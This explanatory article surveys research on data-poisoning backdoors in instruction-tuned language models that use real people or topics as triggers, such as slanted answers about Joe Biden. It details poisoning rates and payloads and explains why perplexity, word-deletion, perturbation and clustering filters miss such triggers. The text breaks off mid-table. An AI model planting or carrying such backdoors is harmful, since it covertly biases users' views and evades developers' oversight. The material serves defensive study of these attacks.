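# Backdoors triggered by named people and topics in instruction-tuning data, and why input filters miss them

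## What a backdoor in instruction data is, and what can serve as its trigger

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On all other input the model works as its developers intended, so everyday use gives little sign of the backdoor. Some attackers plant backdoors by editing a model's weights directly. An easier method is to tamper with the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, and one version of this attack uses a real person, company or topic as the trigger. The resulting model might disparage one politician and treat everyone else fairly.

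### Instruction tuning and poisoned examples

After its initial training, a language model predicts how a text continues. Instruction tuning is the further training that turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, adjusting it until it assigns each response a high probability given its instruction. Alpaca, a Stanford model attacked in several of the experiments on this subject, was trained on about 52,000 such pairs, all generated by an OpenAI model. Many developers do not produce their own pairs. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* that practitioners commonly save money by paying outsiders to annotate data or by downloading public datasets.

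This dependence on other people's data makes it possible to poison the data by adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Data poisoning also happens outside laboratories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes how the Microsoft chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and how a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

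A poisoned instruction pair can look innocent. In an example from Yan and colleagues, the instruction asks for an analysis of Joe Biden's health care plan. A clean response would say what the plan contains and how people have judged it. The poisoned response is just as fluent and relevant, but it dwells on the plan's failings and leaves the reader with a poor opinion of Biden. The pair contains no code word and no order to be negative. If the dataset holds enough such pairs, the model learns to give unfavourable answers to questions about Biden.

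The developer's ordinary training procedure does the rest. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, a paper on removing backdoors, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum over the clean and the poisoned examples together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}\,\cup\, D_{\text{poison}}} \log P(y \mid x;\theta)$$

Here x is an instruction, y its response and θ the model's parameters. Both sorts of example enter the sum in the same way, so the model learns the payload just as it learns to summarise an email. The attacker needs no access to the training run.

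The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Yan and colleagues mostly used 1%, which for Alpaca means 520 pairs, and went as low as 0.05%, or 26 pairs. At these rates the attacker needs to supply little data, but the rate is a less reliable measure of how strongly the poison affects the model. The original Alpaca data contain only seven instructions that mention Joe Biden, so 520 poisoned pairs make up nearly everything the model learns about him during instruction tuning. The same rate would have less effect on a subject with more clean examples in the data.

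### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In Yan and colleagues' version, the attacker can only slip a small amount of data into the instruction-tuning set, with no control over the training algorithm or anything that happens once the model is in use. The poisoned data might arrive in a dataset that the attacker publishes and promotes, or through an annotation service. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) describes another route, in which many participants tune a shared model, each on its own data. Any of them can contribute poisoned data, and nobody oversees the whole process. Yan and colleagues say that inserting the data is a significant obstacle, since outsiders cannot easily reach a developer's instruction data.

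The developer and the users are innocent, which distinguishes this attack from better-known ones. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and words a request to get around the model's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants malicious text where the model will read it during use, such as in a document it retrieves. When a backdoor's trigger is a topic, the attacker's work ends before the model is deployed. A user who asks in good faith about Biden's health care plan then sets off the backdoor by asking.

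In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) study a different attacker, the model builder, who wants to push opinion one way and distributes the finished model through a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. A builder can poison any share of the data, even all of it, so the experiments show how effective a backdoor can be but are weaker evidence about an outsider who controls a few hundred examples. When the builder is the attacker, only the people who receive the model can look for a backdoor, whereas an innocent developer has good reason to inspect the training data.

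### Three kinds of trigger

The earliest backdoors in language models attacked classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and used strings that rarely occur in normal writing. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a typical case, in which a backdoored sentiment classifier labels a text negative if it contains the letters "tq". Lyu's attack on models that read clinical notes uses "mn" and "cf" in the same way. Min and colleagues use "BadMagic" in their experiments on larger generative models. All of these strings are rare-token triggers. Their rarity helps the attacker because the model easily learns to link the trigger to the payload, and the backdoor seldom activates by accident.

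A fixed-phrase trigger is a specific phrase of ordinary words that the attacker adds to prompts on any subject. Min and colleagues use "Current year: 2024" and "Discussing OpenAI". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a worked example with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". A user asks for the capital of Peru and wrongly suggests that it may be Quito. The model normally answers Lima, but when "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, it agrees with the user. Das and colleagues tested even more ordinary triggers, including "honestly", "truck" and "btw".

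An entity trigger fires when the prompt is about a named person, organisation or topic. The attacker adds nothing to the prompt.

| | Rare token | Fixed phrase | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "BadMagic" in the middle of a question | "Discussing OpenAI" before a question about deserts | A question about Joe Biden's health care plan |
| What the attacker inserts | A string that hardly occurs in normal text | A set phrase of ordinary words | Nothing |
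| Does the prompt stay coherent? | No, the string has no meaning there | Each part reads normally, but the phrase has no bearing on the question | Yes, fully |
| Who sets it off | Someone who knows the string | Usually someone who knows the phrase; a common wording may catch others | Anyone who asks about the subject |
| How precisely a defender can remove it | Exactly: delete the string and the question is intact | Almost exactly, once the defender knows the phrase | Poorly: without the subject there is no question left |

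The row on who sets the backdoor off describes both an advantage and a disadvantage for the attacker. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that backdoors with unusual triggers survive routine evaluation because only an adversary who knows the trigger will ever type it. An entity trigger lacks that protection, since any tester who asks about the subject will see the payload. But the payload is hard to recognise, because a clean model also gives an unfavourable answer about a politician now and then.

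A common word used as a trigger is a borderline case. In a demonstration in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning*, a user tells ChatGPT to append a malicious link whenever a question contains words like "Firstly", and it complies. This happened within one conversation, with no training, but it illustrates how a common word could trigger the attack for people who have never heard of it. "Firstly" would still be a fixed-phrase trigger, because it is unrelated to the subject of the question and a defender who knew of it could delete it without losing anything.

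Removing a trigger from a training set works much as it does in a prompt. A developer who learns that "BadMagic" is a trigger can drop every example that contains it without losing useful data. But if the developer suspects that someone has poisoned the examples about Biden, dropping them all would also remove the clean ones.

There are other kinds of trigger besides these three. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes how triggers developed from particular words to sentence structure, then to writing style and the wording of whole prompts. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses "benign trigger" for any condition that arises in ordinary use, such as the length or language a user requests. An entity trigger belongs to this wider family, but it is also the subject of the answer, which matters to an attacker who wants to influence opinion. A slur on a politician is effective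 only in answers about that politician, and those are exactly the answers the trigger selects.

Das and colleagues call a trigger syntactic if specific tokens define it and semantic if the meaning of the input does. Rare tokens and fixed phrases are both syntactic triggers, but a filter that looks for odd strings can detect a rare token like "BadMagic" much more easily than a fixed phrase like "Discussing OpenAI".

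### A name as marker and a name as subject

"Discussing OpenAI" contains the name of a real company, but it is an arbitrary marker rather than an entity trigger, and some other phrase could have served as well. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the backdoored model refuses to answer the prompt "Discussing OpenAI. Name two types of desert biomes". Another prompt asks for some web-page code and has the word "OpenAI" inserted in the middle of the sentence. Neither prompt asks for information about OpenAI.

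In "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan", the name is the subject of the prompt. Deleting a name is a simple way to tell whether it is the subject or only a marker. If the question stays the same, the name was a marker. An entity trigger, as the term is used here, is a name whose deletion changes the question or leaves it without meaning, because the prompt was about that name.

Yan and colleagues build this into their definition. Their attack, virtual prompt injection (VPI), starts from a "trigger scenario", a set of instructions that share some characteristic. Since nobody can list every possible question about a person, a short description such as "discussing Joe Biden" defines the set. The attacker also has a hidden instruction in mind, the virtual prompt, for example to portray Biden badly. With *Xₜ* for the trigger scenario and *p* for the virtual prompt, the backdoored model *M* should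 behave as follows:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \text{ followed by } p, & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user never types *p*, and the poisoned training pairs don't contain it either, so the model has to infer it from the responses.

Under this definition, a question about the president who took office in January 2021 falls within the trigger scenario even though it doesn't name him. A trained model may not react to such a question, however. Yan and colleagues avoided test questions worded too much like the training questions, so the model is unlikely to be merely recalling sentences it has seen. But the test questions quoted in the paper all contain the words "Joe Biden", so a model that reacts only to the name would do about as well on them as one that reacts to any reference to him.

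Labels in the literature can hide whether a trigger is a fixed phrase or a topic. In Min and colleagues' main experiments, "VPI" means the attack that puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of every instruction. Their appendix separately tests "VPI-Semantic", in which the trigger is the topic of Joe Biden. Two table rows marked VPI may therefore concern different kinds of trigger, and a defence that works against one may not have been tested against the other. The description "used a name as its trigger" is ambiguous in the same way.

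An attack with an entity trigger may not strictly be a backdoor. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that the rigorous term for VPI is "targeted poisoning", and explain later in the paper that this is because the trigger is part of the core meaning of the input. They have in mind the categories of Cinà and colleagues, for whom backdoor poisoning causes errors on inputs that carry a specific added pattern, while targeted poisoning causes errors on a chosen set of clean inputs. An ordinary question about Biden is a clean input, so VPI fits the second category, though imperfectly. Cinà and colleagues remark that attacks aimed at specific test inputs are not expected to carry over to others, whereas VPI is useful only if it works on questions the attacker has never seen. Yan and colleagues keep the looser term "backdoor" because the attacker does define a trigger scenario, and Das and colleagues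 likewise write of "semantically-triggered" backdoors.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the payload. In the form that Min and colleagues give:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses that show the payload}}{\text{number of triggered prompts}} \times 100\%$$

For many inserted triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) alone is enough to measure the backdoor's effect. One payload in Min and colleagues' experiments is the sentence "You are stupid!" A clean model would be very unlikely to give that answer when asked for the three primary colours, so practically all of the measured ASR is due to the attack.

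Entity triggers usually come with payloads that also occur in ordinary use, such as a critical answer, so attack success rate (ASR) alone can be badly misleading. Yan and colleagues' unpoisoned Alpaca model responded negatively to 35.5% of their test prompts about Donald Trump and 52.2% of those about censorship. An attack on censorship that had no effect could therefore have had an ASR of 52%. An attack's effect is roughly its ASR minus the clean rate, which is the share of the same prompts on which an unpoisoned model shows the same behaviour. When Yan and colleagues steered the model towards praise of Biden, 93.0% of responses were positive, but 82.5% had been positive before, so the gain was 10.5 percentage points. A small gain may reflect a high clean rate, which leaves little room for any attack to show an effect.

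A clean rate is harder to measure for an entity trigger. With "BadMagic", the experimenter can run the same question through the same model with and without the string. A question about Biden has no version without the trigger, so the comparison needs a second model. Yan and colleagues trained two comparison models, one on the original Alpaca data and one on Alpaca plus the same questions about the subject with honest responses. The second shows whether extra, unslanted material about Biden also changes the answers. They also asked the poisoned model about neighbouring subjects, such as Kamala Harris, to see whether the payload had spread.

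Khilar uses "clean accuracy" for a different measure, the share of untriggered prompts that the backdoored model answers correctly. It indicates whether the owner would notice a general decline. Das and colleagues report the unattacked model's score beside every attacked one, but their score is an average grade for negativity, which another language model assigns on a scale from 0 to 10. A value of 0.5 on their rescaled measure does not mean that half the answers were negative, and it cannot be compared with an ASR of 50%.

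## Why a natural name gives input filters little to detect

An input-anomaly filter flags prompts or training examples that look unusual. A developer can run one over the training data to remove poisoned examples, and over users' prompts after deployment to stop triggers before they reach the model. Researchers designed the best-known filters between 2018 and 2021, mostly to protect classifiers against triggers that an attacker inserts. With an entity trigger, the attacker doesn't need to insert anything into the prompt, because an ordinary question about Joe Biden can activate the backdoor.

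### What the poison changes

The probability of a training pair, with instruction x and response y, has two factors:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first, p(x), is how likely it is that someone writes this instruction. The second, p(y|x), is how likely a particular response is once the instruction is fixed. If an attacker supplies a share ε of the data and draws it from a different distribution q, the developer trains on a mixture:

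$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(x)\,p(y\mid x) + \varepsilon\,q(x)\,q(y\mid x)$$

With a rare-token trigger, q(x) is very different from p(x). Hardly anyone writes "Name the three BadMagic primary colours", so a filter can pick out that instruction without looking at the response. With an entity trigger, every poisoned instruction is something an ordinary user might write, and the harmful part is the slanted response, drawn from q(y|x).

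Yan and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same Biden instructions, paired with honest responses. It answered 0.5% of the test questions about him negatively, against 44.5% for the poisoned model, so the difference came from the responses. A filter that reads only the instructions must give both sets of Biden examples the same scores, so it cannot tell the harmful set from the harmless one.

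At a poisoning rate of 1%, the overall distribution of instructions can shift by at most one percentage point, but nearly all the responses about Biden in the mixture come from the attacker.

Filtering prompts after deployment is even harder. Suppose two chat services receive the question "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan", and only one of them runs a poisoned model. Any filter that uses only the prompt must either block the question at both services or allow it at both.

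This argument applies in full only to filters that use the input alone, namely perplexity and word deletion. Perturbation tests and clustering also query the trained model, which gives them some information about p(y|x). Entity triggers are a problem for these methods too, but for other reasons.

### Perplexity of the whole text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. To get the perplexity, take the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, as in the training loss of Min and colleagues, divide it by the number of tokens, T, and take the exponential:

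$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a limit, which the developer sets by scoring text known to be clean.

A famous name doesn't make the text as a whole much less predictable, which is the change that filters for unpredictable text rely on to detect a trigger. "Joe Biden" appears many times in the training data of a language model trained on recent text, so the model can easily predict the surname after "Joe". Lowering the filter's limit enough to catch the poisoned questions would also catch the clean ones, since they are the same kind of sentence.

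Whole-text perplexity can miss even nonsense strings because it averages over all tokens. One absurd token raises the average a great deal in a six-token text but only a little in a sixty-token one. Harmless texts can also have high perplexity throughout, for example because they use technical vocabulary. Both problems are reasons to compare a text with a slightly altered copy of itself rather than with a single threshold for all texts.

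### Deleting one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, make that comparison. Their filter computes the perplexity p₀ of the sentence, deletes each word in turn, and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is the drop:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A word that doesn't belong in a sentence makes the words around it harder to predict, so deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply and gives the word a high score. The filter removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. Qi and colleagues compute perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They tune the threshold on clean text, or set it to zero if they have none. Their standard example is "I really love cf this 3D movie", in which "cf" is the trigger.

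An example with invented numbers shows why this works on a nonsense token and not on a politician. Treat each word as one token, and suppose that a scoring model gives these texts the following total probabilities:

| Text (all figures invented) | Total probability | Words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the three BadMagic primary colours | 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 | 215.4 |
| Name the three primary colours | 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 15.8 |
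| Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan | 10⁻⁹ | 6 | 31.6 |
| Analyze Joe health care plan | 10⁻¹¹ | 5 | 158.5 |
| Analyze health care plan | 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 56.2 |

The perplexity in each row is the inverse of the total probability, raised to the power of one over the number of words. For the first row, that is 10 to the power 14/6, or 215.4. With a limit of 100 for both kinds of test, the sentence with "BadMagic" fails on whole-text perplexity. The word itself also fails, because deleting it lowers the perplexity to 15.8, which gives it a suspicion score of 199.6. The question about Biden passes the whole-text test at 31.6. Deleting "Biden's" leaves a broken sentence with a higher perplexity, so the word's score is −126.9. Deleting the full name also gives a negative score, −24.6, because the filter measures how well words fit the sentence, and the name fits.

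In the scores that Qi and colleagues report from real movie reviews, inserted strings and normal words overlap. The inserted strings "mn" and "tq" scored 148.78 and 211.49, but a third, "mb", scored only 86.88. The word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review, so no threshold could remove that "mb" and keep "soccer". The filter also wrongly removed "Jagger", at 85.85, from a sentence about the singer's acting. Most of the normal words it removed were rare, as unusual surnames are.

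If a filter mistakenly deletes "Biden" from a question about Biden, it may well prevent the biased answer, but it also prevents an honest one. In the movie-review experiments, by contrast, deleting the trigger word cut the attack success rate from 100% to about 18% and left the review readable, so the classifier could still classify it.

The method is already weaker against triggers made of normal words. On one classifier, where both attacks started with a 100% success rate, deletion reduced the rate by 59.7 percentage points for rare-word triggers but only 24.4 for a fixed inserted sentence. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has difficulty with inserted sentences that fit the context, and with triggers that insert nothing, such as a sentence structure. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) similarly write in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* that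 perplexity tests in general may fail when the trigger is a grammatical and innocuous phrase.

### Perturbing the prompt

A perturbation test changes the input and checks whether the output changes. If the model gives the same answer however much of the text the test replaces, a small part of the text may be determining that answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, introduced the idea for image classifiers by superimposing other pictures on the input. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended it to text. Their filter makes N copies of the incoming text and replaces a different selection of words in each. It then runs every copy through the classifier and computes the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of how undecided the classifier is:

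$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

Here M is the number of classes and yᵢ is the probability of class i. A classifier that gives 99% to one of two classes has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one split 60 to 40 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The filter adds up the entropies of all N copies and flags the input if the total is low. When set to reject 3% of clean inputs, it let through an average of 1.1% of triggered texts.

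*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) needs only two runs of the classifier to check an input. The defender first chooses a class to protect, such as "not spam" in a spam filter. The defender then picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model, until adding the word to clean texts lowers the probability of the protected class by a set amount, such as 0.1. When the filter is in use, it adds this word to each input that the model puts in the protected class. If the probability falls as expected, the filter treats the input as clean. If the probability hardly changes, the filter flags the input, because something in it is keeping the classification fixed. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the size of this change as an anomaly score, and does the same with the change in perplexity when a word is deleted.

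Triggered inputs are robust because the backdoored classifier learns to ignore everything but the trigger. Attackers train it to do this by putting the trigger into many unrelated texts and giving them all the same label. When Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger "cf" into strings of random words, their two backdoored models still chose the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. The theorem that justifies their filter assumes that the trigger works on any text the model would otherwise put in another class. Gao, Kim and colleagues likewise restrict their method to triggers that work regardless of the rest of the input, and say that a stronger attack is easier to detect.

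A biased answer about a politician breaks these assumptions. An open-ended answer has no fixed list of classes, so a defender has no class probabilities to compare. Even if the defender sorts the answers into negative, neutral and positive, the name does not determine the category. Yan and colleagues note that some test questions about Biden ask for a plain fact, such as whom he served under as vice president, and others ask for his achievements. Answers to such questions may never turn negative unless their quality collapses. The poisoned examples taught the model to be unfavourable in discussions of Biden, and none of them paired random text containing his name with a fixed label.

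In Yan and colleagues' results, the poisoned model's tone varied more than the unpoisoned model's, whereas a perturbation test takes low variation as the warning sign. The unpoisoned model answered 82.5% of the Biden questions positively, 17.5% neutrally and none negatively, which gives an entropy of 0.67 bits. The model poisoned to disparage him answered 44.5% negatively, so its entropy is at least 0.99 bits however the remaining answers divide between neutral and positive. The comparison is rough because it covers 200 separate questions, not altered copies of one.

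The output should also depend on the name. In a clean movie-review classifier, no single word should decide the verdict on every review, so heavy dependence on one word is suspicious. But given a question about Biden, any competent model answers about Biden while his name remains, and about someone else once a perturbation replaces it. A filter that flagged this dependence would flag every question about a person.

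Backdoors that work only in one context have caused similar difficulty in image recognition. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes attacks in which a pattern causes errors only on images of one class, and cites work that found them stealthier than attacks that work on any image.

### Clustering internal representations

The fourth family examines the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the observation that a poisoned classifier can put two inputs in the same class for different reasons. For example, it labels a clean negative review negative because the reviewer complains, but labels a poisoned positive review negative because of the trigger. The activations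 should differ between the two cases.

The method trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example. It separates the examples by class label, compresses the activations to a few dimensions, and divides each class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means. Since k-means always produces two clusters, poisoned or not, the defender needs a further test to decide whether the division means anything. Chen and colleagues offer three:

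- Relative size. Clean classes tended to divide into clusters of roughly equal size, while poison formed a small cluster of its own.
- The silhouette score, which rates how clearly the two clusters separate. They suggest treating scores above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 as a sign of poison.
- Reclassification. The defender trains a new model without one cluster and then has the new model classify the removed examples. Clean examples mostly get their original labels back, and poisoned ones mostly get the label they had before the attacker changed it.

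Chen and colleagues tested the method on text using movie reviews that ended with the signature "travelerthehorse", which is very unlike natural language.

Instruction data have no class labels to separate the examples by. If a defender clusters the whole dataset, questions about politics will lie apart from questions about cookery, as they would in clean data. Every minor subject will form a small cluster, so a cluster's small size doesn't show that it is poisoned. The defender could instead treat each subject as a class and look for two clusters within it, but the method also assumes that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class. In the poisoned Alpaca data, 520 of the examples about Biden are poisoned and seven are clean. Even if the method separated them perfectly, the defender would discard the smaller cluster as poison, losing the seven clean examples and keeping the 520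 poisoned ones.

Evidence from image models suggests that the separation would often be poor anyway. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* reports that poisoned and clean images do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors that nobody had planted in image classifiers. Sets of clean images and sets containing backdoor inputs had overlapping silhouette scores, and many of the clean sets scored higher. This result is only suggestive for language models, but there too the method has to find a trigger made of features the model already uses on clean inputs.

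Reclassification is the part most likely to also work when the trigger is a natural name. A developer could train a model without any of the Biden examples, ask it the questions from those examples, and compare its answers with the original responses. The original responses would look unusually hostile by comparison. This would take an extra training run for each suspected subject, and it would no longer be an input filter, because it compares responses.

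### When the wording does give a name away

A name is natural only in a suitable sentence. In "Discussing OpenAI. Name two types of desert biomes", the mention of OpenAI doesn't lead into a question about deserts, so a good language model should assign the question a somewhat lower probability than it would alone. Raghuram and colleagues make the same observation about a neutral phrase, "tell me seriously", which is likely to be a non sequitur when inserted at a random point in a review. A fixed-phrase trigger therefore leaves some trace in p(x), but a filter would need to delete whole phrases to find it. A filter that deletes one word at a time is badly suited to this, because removing "OpenAI" leaves the fragment "Discussing", which is no more fluent than before.

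An obscure name can raise perplexity even in a sensible question, as "Jagger" did. A recent name can do the same if the scoring model is old, since GPT-2's training data doesn't cover anyone who became known after 2019. But high perplexity caused by an unfamiliar name isn't evidence of poisoning. Clean questions about that person would get the same score, so a developer who filtered by it would remove lesser-known people from the training data and keep famous politicians.

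### Counting names

A perplexity filter scores each text separately. If an attacker adds hundreds of normal questions about one person, each question's score is unremarkable, but the person appears more often in the data, which a simple count can detect. Counting also tests p(x), the distribution of inputs, but over the whole collection.

The figures for Alpaca make the point concrete. Yan and colleagues replaced randomly chosen clean examples with poisoned ones, so the seven original Biden instructions would almost certainly survive. If every poisoned instruction names him, the totals are:

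| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples | Instructions mentioning Biden | Increase | Poisoned share of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7 | none | 0% |
| 0.05% | 26 | about 33 | 4.7 times | 79% |
| 0.1% | 52 | about 59 | 8.4 times | 88% |
| 1% | 520 | about 527 | 75 times | 99% |

A developer who knows to expect about seven mentions of Biden would find even 33 striking, since the count would usually vary by only two or three in either direction if mentions varied purely by chance. But a developer who has only the poisoned dataset doesn't know to expect seven, and can only compare Biden with other names in the same data. In a general-purpose set, 527 mentions of one politician would probably look odd, but 33 might not, because thousands of names appear in a collection of 52,000 instructions and some will be frequent for harmless reasons.

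The starting count matters as much as the number of examples added. Alpaca has 131 instructions about Python programming, so adding 26 would increase the count by about a fifth. If a dataset built for answering questions about American politics had 3,000 clean examples about Biden, adding 26 would increase the count by less than 1%. Counting examples could not distinguish that increase from an ordinary difference between two versions of the data.

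A dataset that hides the increase also dilutes the poison, however. With n clean examples on a subject and m poisoned ones, let r = m/n. Then

$$\frac{\text{count after}}{\text{count before}} = 1 + r, \qquad \text{poisoned share of the subject} = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Both depend on r alone. If the count rises by only a tenth, poison makes up only about a tenth of the instruction-tuning data on that subject. Yan and colleagues measured the effect of this dilution. With poison at 0.5% of the training data, or about 260 examples, the model answered 44.5% of the Biden questions negatively. Adding an equal amount of clean material about him reduced this to 21.5%, and adding twice as much reduced it to 13.0%. The attack still had some effect at that point, since the unpoisoned model answered none of these questions negatively. A subject with a lot of clean coverage is therefore harder to monitor by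 counting, but also harder to poison with a few dozen examples.

A high count doesn't show that anyone has poisoned the data, because the dataset with honest responses to the Biden questions would have the same count as the one with slanted responses. A developer can use counts to choose which subjects to inspect, but has to look in the responses for evidence of tampering.

Raghuram and colleagues combine the two steps by counting words separately for each class of response. For a suspected target class, they compute

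$$\text{LLR}(w; y_t) = \log\frac{\hat P(w \mid y = y_t)}{\hat P(w \mid y \neq y_t)}$$

which is large when the word w is much more common in examples with that response than in the others. They poisoned movie-review data with the ordinary word "Seriously" and left the labels correct. The trigger stood out at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, and at 5% it had the highest score of any word, 2.71 against 2.34 for the runner-up. So a word that reads naturally can still be conspicuous in the statistics. The experiment used small models and reviews with two possible labels. To apply the method to Biden, a developer would first have to sort free-form responses by tone, and then ask whether his name is unusually common among the hostile ones. The method's second step, which inserts each suspect word into other examples to see whether the answer flips, would be less useful, because a backdoor that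 responds to questions about Biden need not respond to his name in a film review.

In theory, natural wording defeats fluency tests at any poisoning rate, because the poisoned instructions are fluent. It gives much less protection against counting mentions of a subject that is rare in clean data, and none against comparing each response with its instruction. Yan and colleagues based their defence on that comparison, because the training pairs omit the hidden instruction and a poisoned response therefore does not quite fit its question.

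## The first experiments with named subjects

Researchers used real names as triggers before instruction tuning became common. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes a poisoned sentiment classifier that rated texts containing "James Bond" as positive, and a poisoned language model that wrote negative sentences after "Apple iPhone". Each of these models performed one task, but an instruction-tuned model performs hundreds, so poison placed in a few tasks might spread to others that the attacker never touched.

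### James Bond in classification data

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, looked for this spread in Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten classification datasets, half on sentiment and half on toxic language. Five of the ten also contained poisoned examples, 20 to 400 in total. In the main experiment, these were negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labelled "positive". They then tested the models on negative texts from thirteen other datasets, including product reviews and hateful comments, with Bond's name inserted.

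With 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive after ten passes through the data, but only 21.4% after two. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

A human checker can easily spot a wrong label, so Wan and colleagues also tried poisoning the data with correctly labelled positive texts about Bond. The attack was not effective with fewer than 100 of these, but 100 led to a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. Each example passes inspection by itself and only the collection is biased, as with slanted answers about a politician.

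Other phrases worked about as well as Bond's name. The model even learned to treat the insult "this talentless actor" as a sign of a positive text. When the researchers instead taught the model to treat Bond's name as a sign of a negative text, it misclassified 81% of the test texts.

In a second experiment, the payload was a useless answer to any request. Wan and colleagues spread the poison over some of 756 training tasks and tested the models on 119 others, such as writing titles and answering questions about a passage. When Bond's name appeared, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 28 for correct answers. Without the name, the model scored slightly better than an unpoisoned one.

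Wan and colleagues put James Bond's name into texts by replacing the names already there, so these prompts were not always about Bond. One test passage is about a gunboat called James Bond. The name triggered the payload whatever the text was about. The experiments are good evidence that a famous name can serve as a trigger, but weaker evidence about prompts that ask about the person.

Their experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the classification experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the error rate of the 770-million-parameter model. In the second experiment, the smallest model lost 36.9 points on the tasks' own scoring scales, while the largest lost 25.0. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, call these findings mixed and note that they cover only three model sizes from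 one family and have no error bars.

### From useless answers to slanted ones

The payload in *Virtual Prompt Injection for Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) was a fluent answer with a slight slant. This is much harder for a user to recognise than a single letter in reply to a request for a summary, which is obviously wrong. The final version of the paper appeared at a conference in June 2024 as *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*.

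The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. Yan and colleagues chose three subjects, Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion, and trained a separate model for each subject and each direction, negative or positive. Each training set contained 520 poisoned pairs, or 1% of the data. The hidden instruction called for a subtly more negative (or positive) tone towards the subject where appropriate. ChatGPT wrote 200 new test questions on each subject.

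ChatGPT also scored each answer's attitude to the subject from −5 to +5, and the researchers counted any score below zero as negative, regardless of degree. For example, the unpoisoned model's answer about the long-term effects of abortion scored −3 and the poisoned model's scored −4, so both counted as negative. Both models' answers scored −3 on the question of whether OpenAI had been involved in controversial work, so the poisoned model's answer counted towards the attack success rate even though the attack had not lowered its score.

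The Yan and colleagues project page gives an example of a successful attack, in which the prompt is a request for an overview of Biden's position on preventing gun violence. The unpoisoned model lists his policies and calls him a strong supporter of prevention, and its answer scores +4. The poisoned model lists much the same policies but adds that many critics consider them inadequate and think Biden has not done enough, which lowers the score to −2. Nothing in the poisoned answer is obviously false, and a reader who saw only it would have little reason to suspect tampering.

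The study includes several comparisons besides the unpoisoned model. One model was trained on the same extra questions about the subject, but with honest answers. Another was trained on data poisoned with AutoPoison, a method other researchers developed at about the same time. AutoPoison attaches the same hidden instruction to randomly chosen questions instead of questions about the subject. The researchers also put the instruction openly in the prompt for the unpoisoned Alpaca and for text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote Alpaca's original training data. The figures below are the percentages of answers that ChatGPT judged negative.

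| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unpoisoned | 0.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
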